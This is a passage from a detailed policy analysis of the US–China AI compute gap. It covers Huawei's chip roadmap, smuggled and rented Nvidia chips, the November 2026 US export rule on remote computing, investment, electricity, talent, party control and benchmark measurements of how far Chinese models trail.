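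Huawei doesn't plan to release an Ascend chip with stacked dies until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly intends to stack its own, denser dies in 2028. From release dates like these, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should roughly match the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. The estimate relies on Huawei's announcements and on rumours about Nvidia's products, some of which have already been delayed, so it could easily be off by a year in either direction.

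### The Horinger data centre

A Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the practical effect of these limits. Cottier and Bye used commercial satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on its roofs. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the type and number of cooling units indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. Four buildings have enough cooling for AI chips and can together supply about 286 megawatts to their computers. Moving fans and what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower suggest that the site is operating, though one of the four buildings had shown no activity by mid-November 2026.

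Cottier and Bye inferred which chips are inside from when each building opened and what Huawei was selling four months earlier, because no image shows the chips. They estimate that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and only two others that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match or slightly exceed it. But it has just 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The previous section estimated that Colossus 2 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks. Horinger would need about six months at the same efficiency, which Huawei's software makes unlikely. Horinger also uses far more electricity for the same work, perhaps three times as much per H100e if its buildings draw similar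 amounts of power.

A Chinese developer might still be able to train a frontier model. It could link several sites, and Huawei doesn't make the best chips available to Chinese labs.

### Licensed and smuggled chips

Until 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best AI chips freely. After the United States restricted those sales, Nvidia designed weaker versions for China, and Washington tightened its rules again each time. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis in the technology and policy newsletter *ChinaTalk*, puts total legal imports of these chips at about 460,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nearly half of that came from the H20, one of the weaker versions, of which Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million.

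The Trump administration then made it possible to sell China a better chip, the H200. It has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and faster memory, and is worth more than six H20s in H100e. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a case-by-case review. The change didn't lead to large deliveries straight away. In April, ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because the orders were unconfirmed and held up by regulators.

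Chinese companies would buy more AI chips if they could. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to receive 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips at their data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents that the US House of Representatives disclosed in November. The US Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without a decision. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that Chinese-owned companies have needed a licence to receive such chips since 2023, even at sites outside China.

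Smuggling may have brought in about as much compute as legal trade, but the amount is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The analysts estimated the total both from chips diverted out of legitimate supply chains and from chips sold in China, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

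The first part of the smuggling estimate starts from indictments and press investigations into missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). This total was reduced because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It was then scaled up to include undetected cases, assuming that investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, and most likely about a quarter. The median result is 530,000 H100e.

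For the second estimate, the analysts multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters have found dozens of dealers, who can work fairly openly because selling the chips isn't illegal there. The analysts assumed that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for companies that import directly. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. To combine the two estimates, they drew thousands of random values from each distribution and averaged them, giving more weight to the estimate from indictments.

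The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but both are weaker than they look. Two cases, both still unproven, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The dealer model takes its main assumptions from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security. ChinaTalk based its estimate of 452,000 H100e on the same study, so its figure isn't independent confirmation. It is safe to say that smuggling has given China hundreds of thousands of H100e, but any estimate above a million relies on guesses about undetected smuggling.

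### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

For years, renting chips was the easiest way for Chinese companies to get around the controls. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the wording didn't make clear whether a Chinese company could rent time on chips that someone else owned. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

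In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms were renting about a million H100 equivalents (H100e), which it called the most uncertain part of its count. Its November estimate was 1.2 million in large clusters, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, have 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese labs could use distant chips for large training runs. By November it was citing an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Those labs could have obtained Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them.

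The US government moved to close this route with a rule that BIS filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site gives, or will give, a Chinese company more than a set amount of compute. Companies from Macau, Iran, North Korea and other places under US arms embargoes fall under the same rule, and so do foreign subsidiaries of all these firms. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits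 in each operation. For the H100 that is:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is less than 1 per cent of Horinger's compute. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed if their owner later rents them to a Chinese firm. If an operator refuses to name its customers, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign.

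Chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a licence regardless of the final customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients with American headquarters, if monthly reports go to the government. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except those between approved companies. The rule also affects Chinese firms that design their own chips and have them made abroad. Until now, foreign manufacturers could often certify such chips themselves as below the legal limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has narrowed this option.

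The rule still has gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese lab can apparently still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. This exemption may be large. The operator of the two biggest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, which both recommends videos and trains frontier models. An inspector would find it hard to tell which of the two a given chip was being used for.

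The bigger doubt is whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. Critics accuse the department of having stalled an earlier crackdown on smuggling, though on 23 November it placed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. Companies may also challenge the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and that it had asked Congress for a new law to regulate it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned the practice.

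ChinaTalk has modelled how much the rule could delay Chinese firms' access to large clusters of a given size. By the end of 2028, the delay would be a little over a month for every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops, or five to six months if it stopped half. Such a delay matters to a close follower, but it is short compared with the lag of several years in China's own chips.

### How large the gap is

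The April count by ChinaTalk remains the clearest public breakdown of where China's compute comes from.

| Source | H100e, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

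A colleague of the article's author separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. A Chinese official said in a speech that the national total at the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). If that refers to the usual precision for training, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is consistent with the table's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

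The total has grown since April. In November, ChinaTalk estimated that rented compute made up about a fifth of all Chinese compute and a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. With 1.2 million H100e rented, that implies about 6 million H100e in total and 3.6 million in large clusters. These numbers are rough, and the model behind them was revised, so not all of the increase since April comes from new chips.

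Published estimates of the American advantage run from about 6 times to nearly 200. They compare different things.

| Advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 6 times | Compute installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms |
| 14 times | Colossus 2 and Horinger |
| 25 times | Nvidia's output in 2026 and Huawei's |
| Nearly 200 times | Nvidia's output in 2026 and Huawei's with Chinese HBM only |

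The lowest figure comes from *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China. It compares the stocks of chips that companies have accumulated and can still use, including imported, smuggled and rented chips on the Chinese side. The ratio of 25 compares what Nvidia and Huawei make in a single year. It leaves out all the foreign chips that China obtains and the chips made by Huawei's Chinese competitors. It also leaves out Google's own chips, but counts everything Nvidia sells, including what goes to Europe, Japan and the Gulf.

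The ratio of chip stocks is more useful than the ratio of production for judging who can train the best model now, because a Blackwell chip rented by a Chinese company works as well as one in a US data center. If China lost its foreign supply, its stock would come to consist mostly of its own chips within three to six years, the lifespan of an AI chip, and the sixfold gap in stocks would widen towards the gap in production.

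Rhodium Group has estimated the gap between the US and China by 2030 under two scenarios. In one, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big US cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. Both results depend heavily on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

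| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement of export controls more than triples the American advantage in compute if Chinese factories struggle, but makes much less difference if they do well. Epoch AI's work on memory and lithography points towards the slow case, though even in the fast case the United States has several times as much compute as China. Rhodium considers an inconsistent mix of the two policies the most likely outcome.

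### Do the controls hold China back or speed up its self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls can cite Huawei's products as evidence. Its best chips of 2025 contained Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. Their successor has smaller dies, and its most common version has slower memory. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Epoch AI attributes much of the lag to the controls, which limit how many chips Huawei can make and how fast they are.

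Opponents of a ban on selling American chips to China argue that it gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument for years. Chinese labs that can't buy from Nvidia have to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and every fault they report helps Huawei improve them. On this view, selling American chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology and leave Huawei with fewer customers. Nvidia would profit from those sales, and Anthropic, a leading supporter of a ban, would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

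Some evidence supports this second view. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for joining stacked dies, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. US controls don't cover these machines, and Huawei needs such equipment for LogicFolding. The controls probably helped push Chinese firms towards stacking dies.

But the argument assumes that China would settle for dependence on American chips if the United States allowed it, and Beijing's behaviour suggests it would not. When the United States lifted its ban on H20 sales in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip. If China intends to build its own chip industry anyway, American sales would add to its compute in the meantime without slowing Huawei much. Huawei is already motivated, but its suppliers can't make as much HBM, or processors as dense, as it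 wants.

The two sides also differ over timing. Those who want tighter controls expect recursive self-improvement to arrive soon, so a lag until 2030 may be enough for them. Huang and others who expect more gradual progress care more about the 2030s, when China might have a complete chip industry of its own and the United States would have no supply left to cut off.

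## China's money, electricity, researchers and party control

China is short of advanced chips, but it has most of the other things a frontier developer needs. It has rich technology companies, the world's largest electricity system and a large share of the world's AI researchers. It also installs more factory robots each year than all other countries combined. The Communist Party can direct these resources towards AI, though it has also held back the companies that use them.

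### Private investment, state funds and company spending

In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The figures come from the data company Quid, which tracks venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A few huge deals account for much of the difference. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round, more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised that year.

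Quid's data leave out government money, which matters more in China. Chinese government "guidance funds" invest public money in companies to earn a return and advance the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies from 2000 to 2023. It reports that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. The Chinese total is hard to add to the private figures because it covers 24 years and many kinds of AI company, few of which build large models. But even if the funds had invested all of it in the last ten of those years, they would have invested only about $18 billion a year. Adding that to China's private investment in 2025 would cut the ratio from 23 to about 9.

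Large companies also build data centres out of their own profits. Moody's, a credit rating agency, expects capital expenditure by leading Chinese technology companies to reach about $140 billion in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Moody's expects more than $785 billion from six American companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could account for half of the Chinese total. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reports that the company planned to fund much of its spending from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion.

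Bank of America estimated China's total AI capital expenditure for 2025 at up to $98 billion, about a fifth of what the consultancy Bain expected in the United States, according to The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a Bank of Finland (BOFIT) bulletin, reports that Rhodium Group compared only companies' investment in data centres and found the US total to be about 10 times China's.

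| Measure, $ billion | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | 12.4 | 285.9 | 23 |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2013–2025 | 131.8 | 757.3 | 6 |
| All AI capital expenditure, 2025 | up to 98 | about 490 | 5 |
| Large technology companies' capital expenditure, 2026 | 140 | 785 | 6 |

The often-quoted ratio of 23 is therefore a poor guide to the overall gap, which is probably between fivefold and tenfold. Moody's adds that buildings and cooling systems cost much less per megawatt in China. This narrows the gap only slightly, because chips take up most of the budget. On Nvidia's figures for a gigawatt site, halving every cost except chips would save about 18 per cent.

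Chinese companies are spending close to their limits. Tencent's capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent's free cash flow fell to minus 69 billion yuan and Alibaba's to minus 34.5 billion. American companies are under similar strain but have larger profits to draw on.

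Limited access to chips may stop Chinese companies from spending the money they have. On 19 November 2026, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changing compute policies around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for data centres and investment. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) also reports that he expects cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 per cent next year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter, and that he blamed the slowdown on new export controls and uncertain supplies.

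The state may invest on a larger scale. According to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, officials are drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them and link them by 2028. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. With the power grid included, the total could reach $735 billion. Bloomberg relies on unnamed sources, who say the details could still change.

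The plan comes to $59 billion a year, on top of what private companies spend. But Chinese suppliers are to provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. If chips took up 60 per cent of the budget and cost $20,000 each, like Huawei's 950DT, the state would need about 1.4 million Chinese chips a year:

$59 billion × 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 1.4 million

That is nearly everything Huawei expects to make in 2026. Without a large rise in production, the state would mostly be taking chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese buyers.

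### How far electricity can make up for weak chips

China builds power stations much faster than the United States. Its National Energy Administration reported about 3,890 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16 per cent more than a year earlier. The increase, about 540 gigawatts, was roughly ten times what American developers added. About four-fifths of it was wind and solar power, which produce well below their maximum most of the time, so consumption gives a fairer comparison. Chinese electricity use rose by about 5 per cent in 2025, or 500 billion kilowatt-hours:

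500 billion kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 57 gigawatts

China therefore supplied an extra 57 gigawatts around the clock, enough for about sixty sites the size of Colossus 2. American consumption rose by about 2 per cent, or roughly 10 gigawatts.

The Next Web (2026) reports that China's reserve margin, the generating capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80 per cent, while decades of low investment in the American grid could slow the growth of AI. The Chinese figure overstates the spare capacity because it counts solar panels at full power even if demand peaks after dark. Several provinces rationed electricity in 2021 and 2022. Even so, Chinese developers rarely face the long waits for a grid connection that delay American projects.

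China has still built less data-centre capacity than the United States. According to International Energy Agency figures reported by Crowdfund Insider, China had 28 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and the United States had 52. The agency expects China to reach 67 gigawatts by 2030 and the United States 100. These totals include data centres that do no AI work. China has more than half the American capacity but only about a sixth of the AI compute, even counting the chips it rents abroad.

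Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but the chips cost far more than their power. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100e, and Huawei's Horinger site may need three times as much. If electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 8 cents in the United States, powering an H100e for a year would cost about $1,100 at Horinger and $600 at Colossus 2. Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and provides half an H100e, which works out to $40,000 per H100e, or $8,000 a year if the chips last five years. Free electricity would reduce the combined cost of chips and power by only about an eighth.

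China needs little of its new electricity for Huawei's chips. At Horinger's rate, the company's entire 2026 output would draw about 2.2 gigawatts, 4 per cent of the extra power that China supplied in 2025. The surplus would become an advantage if chips became plentiful in China while American companies were still waiting for power.

### Where AI researchers train and work

The best-known count of AI researchers comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that the Paulson Institute used to run. Its analysts sampled researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2022. They counted researchers as coming from the country where they took their first degree and as working where their employer or university was based. They also defined a more select group, limited to researchers whose papers the organisers had chosen for oral presentation, about the top 2 per cent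 of papers.

| Share of NeurIPS authors, % | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First degree there, 2019 | 29 | 20 |
| First degree there, 2022 | 47 | 18 |
| Working there, 2019 | 11 | 59 |
| Working there, 2022 | 28 | 42 |
| Working there, select group, 2022 | 12 | 57 |

Chinese universities produced far more of these researchers than American ones did, but the United States employed more of them, especially at the top. The employment gap has probably narrowed since. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that covers AI risk, says that more than half of top AI researchers now have a first degree from China and that more of them are staying to work there. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) also finds that the United States is becoming less able to attract AI talent from abroad.

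Return migration explains only part of the change. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. China's gains seem to come more from young people who never leave. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

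Publication counts are seriously limited because the leading American companies now publish little of their best work. An engineer who keeps a training run going across 100,000 chips may never appear in a conference programme. None of these datasets identifies the few people who can build a frontier model. DeepSeek's record shows that China has some of them, though probably fewer than the United States, where researchers have had much more compute to learn on.

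Beijing is trying to keep the AI researchers it has. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Such limits make it harder for American companies to recruit staff or learn secrets. They also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and give Chinese scientists abroad a reason not to come home.

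### Factories, robots and the diffusion argument

China produces close to 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about 17 per cent. In 2024 Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots, which Stanford HAI puts at 54 per cent of installations worldwide, and American factories installed 34,200. A country with this much industry might gain more from AI than one with slightly better models but less industry.

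Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country rises when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if others invented it or dominate the newest industries. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, can improve many industries at once. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan never caught up.

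Ding has been sceptical that China could win with weaker models, although others often use this argument to explain how it could. In a 2023 article, he compared China's international rankings for innovation with its rankings for diffusion, or how widely firms and people use technology. China ranked about 14th on average for innovation but only about 47th for diffusion. He concluded that people who judge China's power by its best companies and laboratories overestimate it.

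More recent evidence is more favourable to China. In a McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 88 per cent of respondents in Greater China said that their organisation used AI in at least one business function, up from 75 per cent a year earlier. The North American figure was 90 per cent. But the survey's Greater China includes Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a company that only writes advertisements with AI counts the same as one that runs its factory with it. Industrial robots are weak evidence too, since most repeat programmed movements and don't need a frontier model.

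Spreading AI successfully would make China richer and stronger, but it wouldn't by itself produce better models than those of the United States. It could do so indirectly if customers paid enough to fund larger training runs, but so far they don't. 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Many Chinese labs give their models away as open weights, a strategy that BOFIT says depends on future income from cloud and support services. BOFIT also describes the industry's profits as weak.

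Wide use also takes chips away from research. A senior official, Liu Liehong, said that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, as BOFIT reports. If a typical model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, the rule from the first section gives:

2 × 30 billion × 140 trillion = 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day

That would keep about 240,000 H100s busy at 40 per cent of their top speed, and chips generating text often run well below 40 per cent. American companies also have to divide their chips between serving users and training models, but they have several times as many.

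China's factories could also help because they make many of the motors, sensors and batteries that robots need, and robots collect data about physical work that no website contains. China might well lead in AI for robots, but this would be a lead in frontier AI only if the data also improved general-purpose models, which nobody has shown at scale.

The changes in Ding's examples took decades. If AI improves at the pace of earlier technologies, China could make up for weaker models by using them better. But if recursive self-improvement begins before that happens, the leader's models might design products and run factories so well that a few months' lead would outweigh years of adoption.

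### Police contracts and AI innovation

China's party-run government buys facial recognition technology from AI companies to watch and control the population. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this demand also led companies to develop more software. The study combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 companies.

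Local police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have affected both unrest and police purchases, so the economists also predicted unrest from weather alone. Some weather makes protests more likely but has no obvious direct effect on police budgets. Unrest predicted this way led to similar purchases. The systems also seemed to work, since weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police already had more of this AI.

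The contracts helped the companies too. Within two years of its first police contract from an area with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found that these police contracts had a larger effect than other government contracts from banks, hospitals and schools in the same areas. Companies without contracts didn't appear to suffer.

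This is good evidence that repression and innovation can support each other, at least in one industry. The likely reasons are steady income and access to police data, such as the faces of 30 million people in one contract from Heilongjiang Province. Such data are little use for training a language model, which learns mostly from text and code. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that a new software product is usually a small advance, and they don't claim that Chinese AI owes most of its success to repression. Facial recognition took far less compute than today's frontier models do, so the Chinese state could promote it without solving its chip problem.

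### What party control costs AI companies

The same government can act against companies with little warning. In November 2020, after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators, officials halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Over the next two years the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value.

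The crackdown's harm to AI is hard to measure because Covid lockdowns, rising American interest rates and the first broad chip controls came at about the same time. It certainly made investors more cautious, but it didn't stop Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek from building models close to the frontier. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to a public meeting with business leaders. Entrepreneurs have reason to believe that the party wants them to succeed in AI, though no court could protect them if the party changed its mind.

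Content rules are a smaller and more predictable burden. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots and make sure their answers reflect "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones. Developers must also reject any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful. The rules exempt systems that the public can't use, so a laboratory can train and test a model before it has to comply with them. Chinese labs have kept close to the American frontier under these rules, which suggests that the rules delay products more than research.

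Blocked deals may do more damage to new companies. In 2026 Chinese regulators blocked Meta's reported $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore. The authorities also reportedly stopped two of its founders from leaving China during the review. The decision kept technology and skilled people from going to an American company. But founders and investors often hope to sell their companies, and after Manus they can't count on a foreign buyer, even if the company moves abroad.

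Beijing's preference for domestic chips probably does more than any of its other policies to keep Chinese companies from building the best model soon. After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing told AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours. The H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba sought for South East Asia would provide more compute than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. China's leaders appear willing to accept weaker models for a few years in return for a secure supply of chips later.

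### Is Beijing aiming for the best models or the widest use?

Some observers see such choices as a sign that China isn't really racing for the frontier. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in 2025 that American companies were fixated on human-level AI while China concentrated on using the technology it already had. Official plans support this view. The State Council's "AI+" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration, and the five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes AI-equipped robots and drones a national goal.

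Others see an attempt to overtake the United States. Bloomberg describes the new data-centre network as part of such an attempt, and a 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Company leaders are more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's Liang has called human-level AI his goal, and Alibaba's Wu has spoken of developing systems that surpass people.

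Both views may be partly right, because companies and officials want different things. Companies choose which models to train, while the state influences which chips they use, where they can raise money and what they may sell. The government wants AI to be widely used, but it has other priorities too. Chinese courts have ruled against employers that dismissed workers because AI could do their jobs. These rulings protect social stability but give companies less reason to adopt the technology.

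The evidence fits a government that wants to lead eventually but doesn't believe the next two or three years will decide the outcome. That belief could change quickly if AI began to speed up its own development. Beijing could then, within weeks, let its companies buy every H200 that Washington would license, but SMIC would still have no EUV machines.

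## How far Chinese models trail, and whether a follower can take the lead

The best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones, a small gap given that Chinese labs have a fraction of the compute. AI improves so quickly that even a severe shortage of chips sets a developer back by only about a year. Chinese labs also shorten the lag by training on the outputs of American models, but this can't take them past those models. To lead, China would need far more chips, a better method of its own or a long pause in American AI development.

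### Measurements of the lag

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on dozens of tests into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on an earlier test. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared models' hacking skills, and Clark (2026) quotes the results in *Import AI 465*. For each Chinese model, the table shows how much earlier an American model had performed about as well.

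| Test | Chinese models | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Dozens of tests combined | Best models, late 2026 | 6.5 | 80,000 Hours |
| CAISI, all subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | Digital Watch |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 | CAISI |
| UK AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | Clark |

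Estimates of how far Chinese models trail have wide margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the ECI when it came out in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek was about eight months behind. But DeepSeek-V3.2's true score could be anywhere from 141 to 147. Epoch AI finds that the highest score rises by 14 points a year, so that six-point range equals about five months of progress.

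The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have equal scores, so an analyst must compare a Chinese model with the next American one above or below it, or fit smooth lines to both series. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. They were also 8 points behind, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

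Scores also depend on whether developers could prepare for the test. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public set of school mathematics problems, but it scored 41.7 per cent to Mythos Preview's 80.1 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test.

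In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that it trailed the best American models in carrying out cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models finished it in six or seven.

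UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert these results into months. They tested only hacking and switched off the American models' safeguards, so users of the public versions would see a smaller difference. UK AISI's earlier comparison found a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones. It covered only open-weight models, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed.

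A small difference in scores can represent several months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent in Stanford's AI Index. On the ECI, where the leading models scored about 150 in 2025, a difference of that size would be 4 points, or three to four months of progress. These figures cover only released models.

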